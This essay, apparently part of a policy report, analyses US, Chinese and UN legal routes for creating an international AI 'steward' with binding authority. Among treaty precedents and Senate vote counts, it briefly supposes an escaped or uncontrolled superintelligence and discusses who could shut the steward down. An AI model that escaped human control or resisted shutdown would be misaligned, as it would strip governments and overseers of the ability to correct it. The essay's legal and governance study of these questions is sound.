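Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to legislate without an "intelligible principle" to guide the recipient. The test is very loose for domestic agencies. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking such a principle only in 1935, and it has upheld instructions as broad as regulating in the "public interest". A federal agency told to "prevent catastrophic risks from AI" would probably survive. Judges may be stricter when the power goes to a foreign body. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, could not agree in advance on how to phase out the pesticide methyl bromide, so they gave themselves the power to grant exemptions later. When an environmental group claimed that the US government had broken those later decisions, Judge Randolph (2006), in *Natural Resources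 Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, held for a federal appeals court that they were not law that US courts could enforce. He added that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions.

*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* opposes this stricter treatment. It argues that countries might not have agreed on methyl bromide without the power to grant exemptions, and that if judges block such bargains, Congress and the president lose a tool for dealing with global problems. This is a good defence of a narrow power to fill in details, but a much weaker defence of giving a steward a general mandate. The note also concedes that an unconstrained power to amend a treaty might fail even the ordinary test.

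The defence of delegation is weakest on the status of the decision-maker. The Constitution's Appointments Clause governs who may hold federal office, and the president and Senate together choose the most senior officials. John Yoo and other critics argue that nobody outside this system may exercise authority under US law. Defenders reply that the clause covers only people who hold office under US law, and that international officials act under international law. McGinnis asks how officials who act only under international law can change Americans' rights at home. The question is harder to answer for a steward, because neither the president nor the Senate could dismiss it.

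As a compromise, McGinnis would let the United States delegate binding power, but only by an Article II treaty, so that the two-thirds Senate vote at the start makes up for some of the control that voters lose afterwards. On this view, a congressional-executive agreement could not give a steward's orders direct force. Congress approved NAFTA by ordinary majorities, and NAFTA created international panels whose rulings on import duties bind under US law, but McGinnis thinks those panels may well be unconstitutional. A congressional-executive agreement would therefore be easier to approve than a treaty but carry a greater risk that a court later strikes the charter down.

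A constitutional argument in favor of an outside body is that the Constitution divides power so that no single government has too much of it, and an outside body can act as one more check on the federal government. This argument supports an inspector, but it counts against a steward with general authority, which would concentrate power that the Constitution divides.

### Which powers could a steward have?

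Inspection looks the easiest to delegate. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors search private property in the United States. Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, recounts that Congress addressed the constitutional concern by requiring a warrant from a US judicial official whenever the owner refuses a search. A steward could pick a suspicious data centre and send human inspectors to apply for a warrant. The judge might refuse, so other governments would have to accept inspections that a US court could stop.

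It also seems possible to delegate technical standards to the steward, if a US agency adopts them. For example, the steward might devise a method for measuring the computing power used in a training run, and the Department of Commerce could make it binding by regulation. The department would have to review each proposal and take responsibility for it. This is a small burden for routine measurements, but a rule that had to change within hours might arrive too late.

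The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and requires its approval before money leaves the Treasury, so a steward could request money from the US government but could not tax Americans or compel payment. The president is commander-in-chief, and a charter that let a steward order US forces into battle would take away a power that neither the Senate nor an ordinary statute can remove. The Supreme Court ruled in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) that Congress could not let even the president cancel individual items in laws already signed, so it is hard to see how Congress could let a steward override statutes.

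Congress could also override the treaty within the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in Medellín that a later federal statute supersedes a treaty provision that conflicts with it. The United States would then be in breach of its obligations to the other parties, but American courts would follow the statute. Only a constitutional amendment, which needs ratification by three quarters of the states, could reliably change this. The rule is a safeguard for anyone who fears a permanent handover, but it also gives Beijing a reason to doubt American promises.

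A charter could put pressure on the United States even if it had no direct force in US law. World Trade Organization rulings are not binding in US law, but other countries can raise tariffs on American exports if the United States ignores a ruling, and the exporters then lobby for compliance. McGinnis thinks this works because exporters gain access to foreign markets in return for the risk. A charter might similarly permit other states to withhold chipmaking equipment. American AI companies would face a similar risk without an obvious gain, so they might oppose ratification from the start.

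### Finding 67 votes

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans in favor. President Clinton had asked for a postponement because he expected to lose. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect every small explosion, and that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them. Senators could raise similar objections to a charter, arguing that monitors might miss secret training runs and that the charter might stop American laboratories from keeping their lead.

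The US Senate rejected the UN disability convention on 4 December 2012, although it should have been far easier to approve than a steward's charter. The convention was modelled on the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the proposed terms of approval would have required no new US law. Sixty-one senators, including eight Republicans, voted for it and 38 voted against, leaving it five votes short of the required two thirds. Some opponents feared that a UN committee would interfere with parents who taught disabled children at home, even though that committee can only make recommendations. People would have much better reason to fear such interference from a steward that could give orders.

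These two defeats are unrepresentative. In April 1997 a Republican-controlled Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for international inspections, by 74 votes to 26. In 2010 thirteen Republican senators voted for the New START nuclear treaty with Russia. Senators will accept intrusive duties when they see a clear security gain and the other side accepts the same duties. However, those treaties limited weapons and did not change how the United States is governed.

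After the elections of November 2026, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). Hanson (2026) notes in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* that the 56 include two independents who caucus with the Democrats. If all 100 senators vote and all 56 are in favour, a treaty still needs 11 Republicans, three more than voted for the disability convention.

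Democrats also won the House, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). A congressional-executive agreement could therefore pass if four Republican senators joined Democrats in voting to end debate. But the new majorities cannot start the process, because only the president can conclude a treaty and send it to the Senate, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. He might find Republican votes that a Democrat could not, as Ronald Reagan did in 1988 when the Senate approved his missile treaty with Moscow by 93 to 5. However, Trump withdrew the United States from dozens of international bodies in January 2026, so he is unlikely to sponsor an agreement.

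### China's procedure and the party

China's constitution divides treaty-making among three institutions. The State Council, which is the cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a group of about 170 legislators who meet between the congress's annual sessions, decides whether to ratify or end important ones. The president carries out the committee's decision. The decision requires only a majority of the committee, and there is no filibuster.

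China's 1990 law on treaty procedure requires the Standing Committee to ratify certain agreements, including political treaties, treaties about territory and agreements that conflict with Chinese statutes. A charter would almost certainly need ratification. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements by itself, perhaps including a protocol on how to test AI models. Chinese leaders can make political commitments as freely as American leaders can.

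China's Foreign Relations Law, in force since July 2023, places foreign affairs under the Communist Party's centralised leadership. It also prohibits treaties that conflict with the constitution and requires that carrying out a treaty not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. A government that wanted to refuse a steward's order could easily cite those clauses, but they would not be a defence under the Vienna Convention.

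In practice the decision lies with Xi Jinping and the small group of party leaders around him. Xi heads the party, its foreign affairs commission and the commission that commands the armed forces. Since 2018 the first article of the constitution has described the party's leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism. A steward with power over the party would contradict that article. The congress approved the 2018 amendments with only two votes against, so the leadership could have the article changed without much trouble, but it would find it difficult to accept a superior.

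Chinese courts would add little to enforcement. The constitution does not settle the rank of treaties in domestic law, and the statutes that give treaties priority mostly concern civil and commercial disputes. Judges also work under the Communist Party's leadership, so it is hard to imagine one enforcing a steward's order against the central government.

China's easy procedure does not guarantee quick ratification. The Standing Committee could have approved the test-ban treaty at any regular meeting over the past thirty years, but the leadership has not wanted it to.

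### Does easier ratification make a firmer promise?

The United States and China joined the Paris Agreement on climate change through different procedures. China's Standing Committee approved ratification on 3 September 2016, and President Obama joined the same day without a Senate vote. Trump took the United States out in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026, while China has remained a party.

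The Senate's two-thirds requirement may make American treaty commitments firmer, but it does not guarantee that they last. The vote normally needs both parties, so a successor from the other party has less reason to reverse the commitment. It also shows foreign governments that the commitment has strong support. McGinnis adds that a demanding Senate gives other states a reason to design better checks into an international body, to win Senate approval. The Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, but the treaty was on Trump's withdrawal list in 2026. It approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and Bush still withdrew unilaterally.

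An agreement that is easy to approve can still last. In China, the leaders who ratify a treaty are still in power years later, and no opposition party is waiting to undo their work. Even in the United States, a congressional-executive agreement can be easier to pass than a treaty and leave more in place if a president withdraws, because a president cannot repeal its statute alone. But China's leaders also face no domestic check if they change their minds. China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, and twenty years later it rejected a tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea under that convention. The United States likewise left the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1985, during a case that Nicaragua had brought against it.

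The difficulty of joining an agreement seems a poor guide to how long a country will stay in it, and the difficulty of leaving is probably a better one. The strongest commitment the United States could offer is an Article II treaty with a statute that funds the charter, gives a federal agency the power to enforce it and bars the president from withdrawing alone. China could pass a matching law, but the Communist Party could change it at any time. American senators would want assurances that don't depend on Chinese courts, such as foreign inspectors inside Chinese data centres, and China would have good reason to demand the same.

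## Amending the UN Charter

States could write the steward's charter into the UN Charter by adding a new chapter and changing the existing articles that conflict with it. Under Article 108, two thirds of the General Assembly must adopt an amendment, and two thirds of UN members must ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. It then binds every UN member.

The UN has 193 members, so each stage needs 129 states. The Assembly threshold is based on the whole membership, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against, and 65 states could block an amendment by staying away. The permanent members have no veto in the Assembly, so it could legally adopt an amendment that all five opposed.

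Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block a Charter amendment by not ratifying it, and Article 108 sets no deadline for ratification. Vetoing a Security Council resolution, by contrast, requires a public vote against it. In practice, a steward amendment would need the approval of two thirds of the US Senate and of the Chinese Communist Party's leaders, as well as ratification by Britain, France and Russia.

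Once in force, the amendment would bind up to 64 states that had not ratified it. They would have one legal argument for leaving the UN. The Charter has no exit clause, but the conference that wrote it in 1945 also approved a statement that the UN would not force a member to stay if an amendment changed its rights and duties without its agreement. The United States and China could not use this argument, because the amendment could not take effect unless both ratified it.

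Article 109 offers a second procedure, a general conference to review the UN Charter. Calling one takes the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the fifteen Security Council members, and every state has one vote at the conference (Ryan, *Reviewing the UN Charter*, 2026). No permanent member can veto the decision to meet, but if all five opposed it, nine of the ten elected members would have to vote in favour. *A Second United Nations Charter* (Global Governance Forum, 2024), a redraft of the whole text by a group of scholars and former officials, calls this "a tall order". The conference recommends changes by a two-thirds vote, and they need the same ratifications as under Article 108, including those of all five permanent members.

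A conference would be a better way to create a steward than a single amendment. Establishing the office means changing several articles at once, and at a conference states can trade a concession on one article for a gain on another.

### What a steward amendment would change

No government has drafted such an amendment. The table lists the articles it would most likely have to change or supplement.

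| Article | What it provides now | What the drafters would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 2(7) | The UN may not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through Security Council enforcement | Which domestic matters the steward may regulate, such as a company's training runs |
| 7 | Lists six principal organs | Whether the steward's office becomes a seventh |
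| 17 | The Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among members | Who pays for the steward's computing power |
| 24 | Gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security | Whether the steward works under the Council or beside it |
| 25 | Members agree to carry out Council decisions | A matching duty to carry out the steward's decisions |
| 27 | Gives each permanent member a veto over Council decisions, except on procedure | Whether the veto covers the steward's orders and its suspension |
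| 92–96 | The International Court of Justice can advise UN bodies, but cannot hear a case against the UN | Whether a court can annul the steward's orders |
| 108–109 | Every amendment needs all five permanent members | Whether states can change or end the mandate more easily |

A new chapter would also have to say who controls the steward's specification and who can switch the machine off.

States might try to avoid amending Article 7, because the UN Charter already lets the Assembly and the Council create subsidiary bodies. A body under the Assembly could do little more than recommend, since the Assembly cannot generally give orders to states. The Council could create a stronger body. In 1993 it set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia by resolution and required every state to cooperate with it. The Council might create a steward in the same way. The resolution would need nine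 votes and no veto, and states would not have to ratify it. But such a steward could act only within the Council's powers over peace and security, and lawyers would dispute whether the Council may delegate its judgment to a machine.

Article 2(7) would obstruct a steward because most of what it might regulate happens inside companies on a state's own territory. The Council can already order measures there once it finds a threat to the peace, but a steward that acted earlier, before a dangerous system was finished, would need a wider exception. Global Governance Forum would replace the clause with one that reserves to states and their people every power the text does not delegate, much as the Tenth Amendment does in the United States, and limits how the UN may use the delegated powers. For example, the UN could impose a global rule only where states are unable or unwilling to achieve a similar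 result themselves. A steward's charter could borrow these limits, but someone else would have to judge whether the steward had respected them.

The choice about the Article 27 veto matters most. If the steward needed the Council's approval to issue an order, the United States could veto the closure of a data centre in Virginia, and China could do the same for one in Guizhou. The steward would have authority over 188 states but could act against each of the other five only with that state's permission. If the veto did not apply, the permanent members would have less reason to ratify the amendment.

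The veto would do more harm if it also covered shutdown. If ending the mandate took an ordinary Council resolution, a single permanent member that profited from the steward could keep it running against the wishes of the other 192 states. The drafters could avoid this by making the mandate lapse unless the Council renewed it, which is how most UN peacekeeping missions work. But any permanent member could then end the mandate by vetoing its renewal, even over a quarrel unrelated to the steward's performance. In February 1999, shortly after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan, China vetoed the renewal of a mission there that most of the Council thought useful.

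Article 108 would also apply to the steward's own chapter, so correcting a mistake in it would again require 129 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members. The chapter could instead contain an easier rule for its own revision. The Global Governance Forum proposes something similar for the whole UN Charter. Its text would let two thirds of members amend the Charter without the consent of all five permanent members, and would require a review conference if ten years passed without one.

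### Priority over other treaties

Under Article 103, a member's duties under the UN Charter prevail over conflicting duties under any other international agreement. Suppose a steward ordered every state to stop exporting a certain type of chip, and one government had promised in a trade agreement to keep exporting it. If the UN Charter made the steward's orders binding, the government would have to stop the exports, and its trading partner probably could not hold it responsible for breaking the agreement.

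The International Court of Justice considered a conflict of this kind in 1992. Libya had refused to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. It asked the court for interim protection, arguing that a treaty on aviation crimes allowed it to try them at home. Before the judges ruled, the Security Council ordered Libya to comply with the demands for the men's surrender. The judges then denied Libya's request, taking the preliminary view that its duty to obey the Council prevailed over the aviation treaty. The ruling suggests that priority extends to later decisions a UN body makes under its Charter powers. A steward's orders would need the same priority, because nobody can write them into the text in advance.

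A standalone treaty does not take priority over states' other treaties, as the Charter does. If a steward under a separate treaty told states to close a data centre and the Security Council told them to leave it open, UN members would have to follow the Council. An amendment to the Charter would bind every member and prevail over their other treaties, and it could not take effect without the consent of both leading states. Neither of the other two routes offers all of this, so an amendment is legally the strongest option.

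Article 103 covers only obligations, so it would not help a steward that could only make recommendations. It ranks treaties against one another but does not give any of them force in a national court, as the Medellín case showed in the United States. It also did not stop the European Court of Justice in 2008 from striking down an EU regulation that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a Security Council sanctions list, because he had not had a fair chance to defend himself. The EU's member states still had a duty to the Council to freeze his assets, but the court would not let the EU carry it out in that form. An AI company facing a steward's order would probably try the same argument.

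### Three sets of amendments in eighty years

UN members have amended the UN Charter on three occasions, according to the dates that Global Governance Forum gives.

| Assembly vote | In force | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1963 | 31 August 1965 | Enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15, with nine votes needed for a decision instead of seven; enlarged the Economic and Social Council from 18 members to 27 |
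| 20 December 1965 | 12 June 1968 | Required nine Council votes instead of seven to call a review conference |
| 20 December 1971 | 24 September 1973 | Enlarged the Economic and Social Council from 27 members to 54 |

All of these amendments changed the size of a body or the number of votes it needs. None created a principal organ, gave the UN a new power over its members or changed the veto. The 1965 amendment only adjusted the review procedure to match the larger Council.

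States have not removed even the parts of the UN Charter that they agree are obsolete. The Charter still provides for a Trusteeship Council, which suspended its work in 1994 after the last trust territory became independent, and it still refers to the "enemy" states of the Second World War. World leaders agreed at a summit in 2005 that both should be removed, but the amendment procedure is so laborious that their agreement has not been enough to start it.

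The review conference has a worse record. Many smaller states disliked the veto in 1945 and accepted the UN Charter partly because Article 109 promised them a chance to review it. If no conference had met by the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the question of calling one would automatically go on the agenda, and a simple majority of the Assembly with any seven members of the Council could approve it.

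In November 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" and under "auspicious international circumstances", and it appointed a committee to propose a time and place. The Council concurred in December, with the Soviet Union voting against. Ponzio (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, reads "at an appropriate time" as a diplomatic way of saying that states did not agree to go ahead. Each time the committee reported, the Assembly decided that the time had not come. The committee stopped meeting in the late 1960s.

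Negotiations on reforming the Security Council have gone on since 2009, and Ryan notes that they have not produced an agreed package. One reason is the veto, and another is that Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats while regional rivals such as Argentina, Italy and Pakistan oppose creating any. The talks have stalled before any permanent member had to decide whether to ratify. A steward amendment might stall at the same point, because states would first have to agree on who would control the specification.

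### Would the permanent members change their minds again?

Supporters of amendment argue that the permanent members might give way over a steward, as they did over enlarging the Security Council. In December 1963, France and the Soviet Union voted against enlargement, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four ratified the amendment within two years. Ryan thinks they changed their minds because decolonisation had brought so many new members into the UN. Membership had more than doubled since 1945, and a government that blocked the amendment would have offended dozens of new states whose support it wanted.

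The usual reply is that the 1965 enlargement of the Security Council left the veto intact. Ryan concedes this, and says it is harder to make powerful states give up a privilege than accept more members. The voting rules support him. Before the enlargement, the five permanent members, voting together, needed two of the six elected members to pass a resolution. Afterwards they needed four of ten. Passing resolutions they agreed on became slightly harder, but each could still block any it disliked. Permanent members would lose far more if a steward could issue orders they could not veto.

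The change of mind was also smaller than it appears from the votes. The Soviet Union had long opposed any amendment while the UN excluded the government in Beijing, so its vote was at least partly a protest about China's seat. The government in Taiwan held that seat in 1963 and voted for the enlargement. The People's Republic took over the seat only in 1971, so the 1963 vote is no evidence about its position, and it is one of the two states that matter most to a steward. The only amendment it has ratified enlarged the Economic and Social Council, where it has no veto to lose.

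The episode does show that a government's vote in the Assembly is a poor guide to whether it will ratify. A government can vote against an amendment to register a complaint, then ratify when it finds itself isolated. Campaigners for a steward would therefore not need to give up if a permanent member voted against their amendment.

A better argument for hope is that superintelligence could make the veto less valuable. The veto protects a state against action by the UN, but not against a rival's superintelligence. A permanent member that expected to lose the race might prefer a steward it had some say over. Britain, France and Russia may already be in that position. But all five permanent members must ratify an amendment, so the decision would rest with whichever of them expected to win, and that state would have the least to gain from sharing control. The argument is strongest while both leading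 states are unsure which of them is ahead.

The permanent members might also ratify an amendment that preserved their privileges by barring the steward from ever acting against any of them. But the other 188 states could still defeat it if 65 of them withheld their votes, and many governments that already resent the veto are unlikely to extend it to a superintelligence. A narrow amendment is most likely to satisfy both groups, such as one creating an office that could verify compliance with AI treaties and report its findings, but not give orders.

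### The campaign for a review conference

The idea of a review conference has revived since 2024. Civil society groups met in Nairobi that year, before the UN's Summit of the Future, and their work led to the Article 109 Coalition. The coalition formally launched in 2025 to press for the conference promised in 1945. In November 2024 the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa jointly called for a review conference under Article 109.

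Justin Haner, a political scientist at Brown University who supports the campaign, listed its backers in *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (2026). Kazakhstan and The Gambia officially endorsed the campaign in September 2025. By July 2026 Romania had called in the General Assembly for states to invoke Article 109, and Kyrgyzstan's president had told his diplomats to start considering amendments and had promised to submit them in September. When Andorra asked candidates for the Security Council whether it was time to revise the Charter, none ruled it out, and Germany called the initiative interesting. In September 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly that the Charter should be reviewed.

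This is more support than the idea has had for decades, but it is far from 129 votes. Haner also reports that 148 countries called for UN reform in September 2025. That is weak evidence of support for using Article 109, since a government can want reform without wanting to reopen the whole text. Takaichi did not mention a conference either in the sentence Ryan quotes. The interest of Council candidates may matter more than their number suggests, because calling a conference requires nine Council votes and nearly all of them may have to come from elected members.

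The leading states' positions are discouraging for an amendment. The United States has been leaving UN bodies and pressing the organisation over money. China speaks more warmly of the UN, and Ponzio takes this as a sign that multilateralism still has powerful supporters. In May 2026 China chaired a Council debate on upholding the UN Charter's purposes and principles, and urged countries to return to its original mission, but a government could take that position and still oppose any change to the text.

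Ponzio thinks the 1950s attempt suffered because states fixated on the veto and the Cold War, and recommends that they agree early about how to negotiate. Poor procedure can sink a text. At the Summit of the Future in 2024, Russia tried to amend the main document from the floor, complaining that delegations had never sat at one table and gone through it paragraph by paragraph. The African states moved to take no action on the amendment, and the Assembly adopted the document, but Russia dissociated itself from the consensus. Better preparation might prevent a similar dispute, but it would not oblige Russia or any other permanent member to ratify what the conference produced.

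Ryan accepts this and argues for a conference based on what it could achieve without ratification. More than 140 of today's members were not among the 51 founders, and a conference would give them a formal say on the text for the first time. The permanent members would have to publicly defend positions they can now leave unstated. Governments could also adopt declarations or agree on how to interpret the existing articles. For example, Article 27(3) already requires a state to abstain from certain Council votes on disputes to which it is a party. States rarely apply this rule, and a conference could reaffirm it. It could also build on the Assembly's 2022 decision to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto.

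Sceptics answer that a conference would raise hopes it could not meet and leave the UN weaker. Some governments also fear that others would use it to dilute existing commitments on human rights and gender equality. Ryan replies that the ratification rule would make a harmful amendment as hard to pass as a useful one, but admits the rule would not prevent a harmful declaration. As a further safeguard, states could agree on the conference's scope beforehand and reaffirm the UN's purposes and principles at its opening.

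This argument is reasonable for Security Council reform, since public pressure might make a permanent member use its veto less. It is weaker for a steward. A conference could declare that no company or state should give an AI authority over other countries without an international mandate. It could also agree that an uncontrolled superintelligence is a "threat to the peace", which would support Security Council action under existing powers, and its debates might settle wording that a later treaty could use. But a declaration cannot create the steward's office, oblige anyone to obey the steward or give anyone the right to shut it down. Ryan also expects careful preparation alone to take years.

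### What a redraft of the UN Charter says about AI

Ryan names three changes that would need an amendment, none of which concerns AI: a more representative Security Council, limits on the veto and a stronger Human Rights Council. The Second UN Charter, the most complete redraft available, proposes more ambitious changes: a parliamentary assembly alongside the General Assembly, an Earth System Council for the environment, a standing peace force and wider powers for the International Court of Justice. Its principal organs all consist of states or people, and it does not put an AI in office.

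Global Governance Forum's *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter* considers AI but does not give it a separate protocol, because the technology changes so fast that the text might be obsolete almost on arrival. It compares such a protocol to the League of Nations drafting one on the steam engine. It prefers to address AI within every area of the UN's work, including human rights, disarmament and the organisation's own procedures and staffing. Under this approach, AI might help UN officials or be the subject of UN rules, but it would not govern. A steward's charter could also become obsolete. Any technical detail in a Charter amendment, such as a limit on computing power, would soon be out of date and would need 129 ratifications to change, so the amendment's drafters would have to put such details in annexes that a smaller body could revise.

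The redraft's new Article 15 comes closest to creating a steward's power, but it gives that power to human delegates. If the two assemblies found an urgent situation that threatened the survival of the human species "in whole or in part", they could pass resolutions that bound all states, prevailed over conflicting treaties and could apply directly to companies. Each resolution would need four fifths of the votes in both assemblies, which in the General Assembly would be 155 states if every member voted. A resolution could restrict states only as far as strictly necessary and could not single out a country, and the International Court of Justice could review it. The drafters' explanation of the article mentions environmental catastrophe, weapons of mass destruction and pandemics. An escaped superintelligence also seems to fit the wording, but winning four fifths of the votes in two assemblies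 might take too long to deal with one.

These limits would be useful in a steward's charter. The steward's emergency powers could begin only after a large majority of states has found that an emergency exists, cover only what is strictly necessary, and remain open to review by a human court.

The redraft keeps the veto, on the view that abolishing it would almost certainly drive the most powerful states out, but lets two thirds of each assembly override it. This is a bet that the permanent members would rather stay and sometimes lose than leave. They would have to ratify even this change, and Global Governance Forum admits that at least one of them might well refuse.

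The proposal would bypass Article 108. States would meet at a conference outside Article 109 and found a new organisation, also called the United Nations. It would come into being once a majority of today's members, 97 states, had ratified its text, even if no permanent member was among them. The new body would take over the old one's assets and duties, every current member would count as a member, and the old UN Charter would end six months later. The proposal cites the US Constitution as a precedent. Amending the Articles of Confederation required the consent of all thirteen American states, so the framers wrote a new constitution that took effect after nine had ratified it.

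The American precedent worked because the powerful states joined. Virginia and New York ratified within weeks of the ninth state, and Rhode Island, the last holdout, gave in when the others threatened its trade. At the UN, the strongest members would be the likely holdouts, and the rest could not put the same pressure on them.

The plan is also legally doubtful. States may found a new United Nations whenever they like, but its charter would be a standalone treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented, whatever its text says about membership. A majority also cannot end the old UN Charter for states that want to keep it. The drafters acknowledge the problem of consent but call it more theoretical than practical, because countries that took part in the new body's work would find it hard to deny that its decisions carried weight.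 That may be true of a resolution on development, but not of an order to close an American data centre, which the United States could refuse because it had never agreed to obey.

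## A new treaty made at its own conference

States that cannot amend the UN Charter can write a separate treaty instead. A group of willing governments calls a conference and sets its rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council has to agree at any stage.

Governments made two well-known treaties this way in the late 1990s. One created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, and the other banned anti-personnel landmines. The United States, China and Russia are not parties to either treaty.

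### Rome, 1998

The idea of a permanent criminal court returned to the UN's agenda in 1989, when Trinidad and Tobago asked for one to try drug traffickers. The International Law Commission finished a draft statute in 1994, and a preparatory committee open to all UN members began revising it in 1996. JURIST's *The Rome Statute* recounts that a smaller meeting in the Netherlands consolidated the articles in January 1998. The committee sent its draft to the conference that April, with more than a thousand passages still in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on.

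Some of the open disputes concerned the court's basic relationship with states. Governments had agreed in 1997 that it should hear a case only if national courts were unwilling or unable to prosecute impartially. According to United Nations (1998), the United States reopened the question by proposing that the prosecutor also defer to any state that announced it would take up the matter itself. The final text included a version of the American proposal.

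Delegates from 160 states began meeting in Rome on 15 June 1998 to negotiate a treaty creating the International Criminal Court. The conference's Final Act lists China, Russia and the United States among the vice-presidents, so the great powers were well placed to shape the treaty. Delegates argued longest over whom the court could try. On the last day, Philippe Kirsch, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the main committee, proposed a compromise package. It allowed the court to try a person if the crime took place on a member's territory or if the accused was a member's national. The court could therefore try an American soldier accused of a war crime in a member state, even though the United States had not joined.

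The United States moved an amendment that would have required the consent of the accused's government. Norway moved that the conference take no action on it, and Norway's motion passed by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. The conference then adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions, in an unrecorded vote requested by the United States (United Nations, 1998). In *Results of the Rome Conference for an International Criminal Court*, Scharf (1998) named the seven states that voted against as China, Iraq, Israel, Libya, Qatar, the United States and Yemen, but only China, Israel and the United States have publicly confirmed their votes.

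The statute needed 60 ratifications. It had 52 by 7 February 2002, according to the Federalist Society's *The United States and the International Criminal Court*. On 11 April ten states handed in their ratifications together, which took the total past 60, and the statute entered into force on 1 July.

The court's supporters defend its jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states by pointing out that any state may already try a foreigner who commits murder on its soil. On their view, the members have pooled a power each already had. The United States replies that a state's power to try foreigners in its own courts does not include a power to hand them over to an international court.

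Even if the supporters are right, their argument would justify only limited powers for a steward. No foreign government has the power to close a data centre in Virginia, and sixty of them acting together would not have it either. But they do control their own markets. They could let a steward ban the sale of an unlicensed AI model in every member state, and an American company that wanted customers there would have to take the ban into account.

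### Ottawa, 1997

The landmine ban grew out of frustration with negotiating by consensus. In May 1996 the parties to a UN convention on inhumane weapons, who decide by consensus, agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. That October Canada hosted a meeting of governments that wanted to go further. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting them all back to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. He had not consulted most of them first, and they had no agreed text.

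Austria supplied a draft, and a core group of small and middle-sized states worked on it through the first half of 1997. The final talks took place in Oslo that September. Only governments that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a complete ban could take full part, and the rest could only observe. The rules also allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

The United States joined late. It asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, a delay before the main duties applied, and a wider right to withdraw. The other delegations refused, the United States gave up, and the conference adopted the text. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, and did so on 1 March 1999.

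A conference on a steward could use a similar entrance test. It might give full rights only to governments that accepted, for instance, that some AI should hold public office and that states should be able to switch it off. This would keep out delegations that came to stall, but under current policies it would also keep out the United States and probably China.

### The voting rule

If a conference decides by consensus, any delegation can stop the text, so a leading state that attends has a veto, whereas under a two-thirds rule it has one vote among perhaps 160. Ponzio reports that multilateral talks often deadlock over whether to decide by consensus or by vote before they reach the substance.

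Voting produces stronger texts but loses the states that the text most needs. In July 2017 a UN conference voted 122 to 1 to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state attended, and none has joined the treaty, which has been in force since January 2021. A conference on a steward could similarly adopt a strong charter, with independent judges and an off-switch under joint control, without the participation of anyone who owns a frontier data centre.

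Consensus carries the opposite risk, that the leading states will stay to the end and remove whatever they dislike, including the shutdown clause. They might still refuse to ratify. The United States obtained several concessions in Rome and voted against the statute anyway.

### The entry-into-force clause

A treaty that takes effect after a set number of ratifications lets willing states start without the unwilling, while one that requires ratification by named states can't take effect until those states ratify. Drafters have also combined the two requirements.

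| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Any 40 states | In force March 1999, without the United States, China or Russia |
| Rome Statute | Any 60 states | In force July 2002, without the United States, China or Russia |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 18 states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States | In force July 1957, with both superpowers |
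| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 states, including industrialised states with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force February 2005, without the United States |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Not in force |

The test-ban treaty shows the risk of a long list of states that must ratify before a treaty takes effect. Its list has 44 states, all of which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. China, Russia, Britain and Pakistan wanted India on the list so that it could not stay outside and keep testing while they stopped. India objected that the clause was an attempt to force it to join, and blocked the text in Geneva partly for that reason.

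The treaty has more than 170 ratifications but is still not in force, because nine of the 44 required ones are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying that it wanted to be in the same position as the United States. A named state can therefore withdraw its consent as long as any other is holding out.

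The treaty has still had some effect. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs a network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. No other country is known to have conducted a nuclear test explosion from 1999 to 2025. But the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

### A steward treaty with 60 ratifications

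Suppose a conference adopts a steward's charter in 2028 by a two-thirds vote, with the two leading states, the United States and China, voting against it. The drafters could have let the charter take effect once any 60 states ratify it, or they could have required that the 60 include both leading states.

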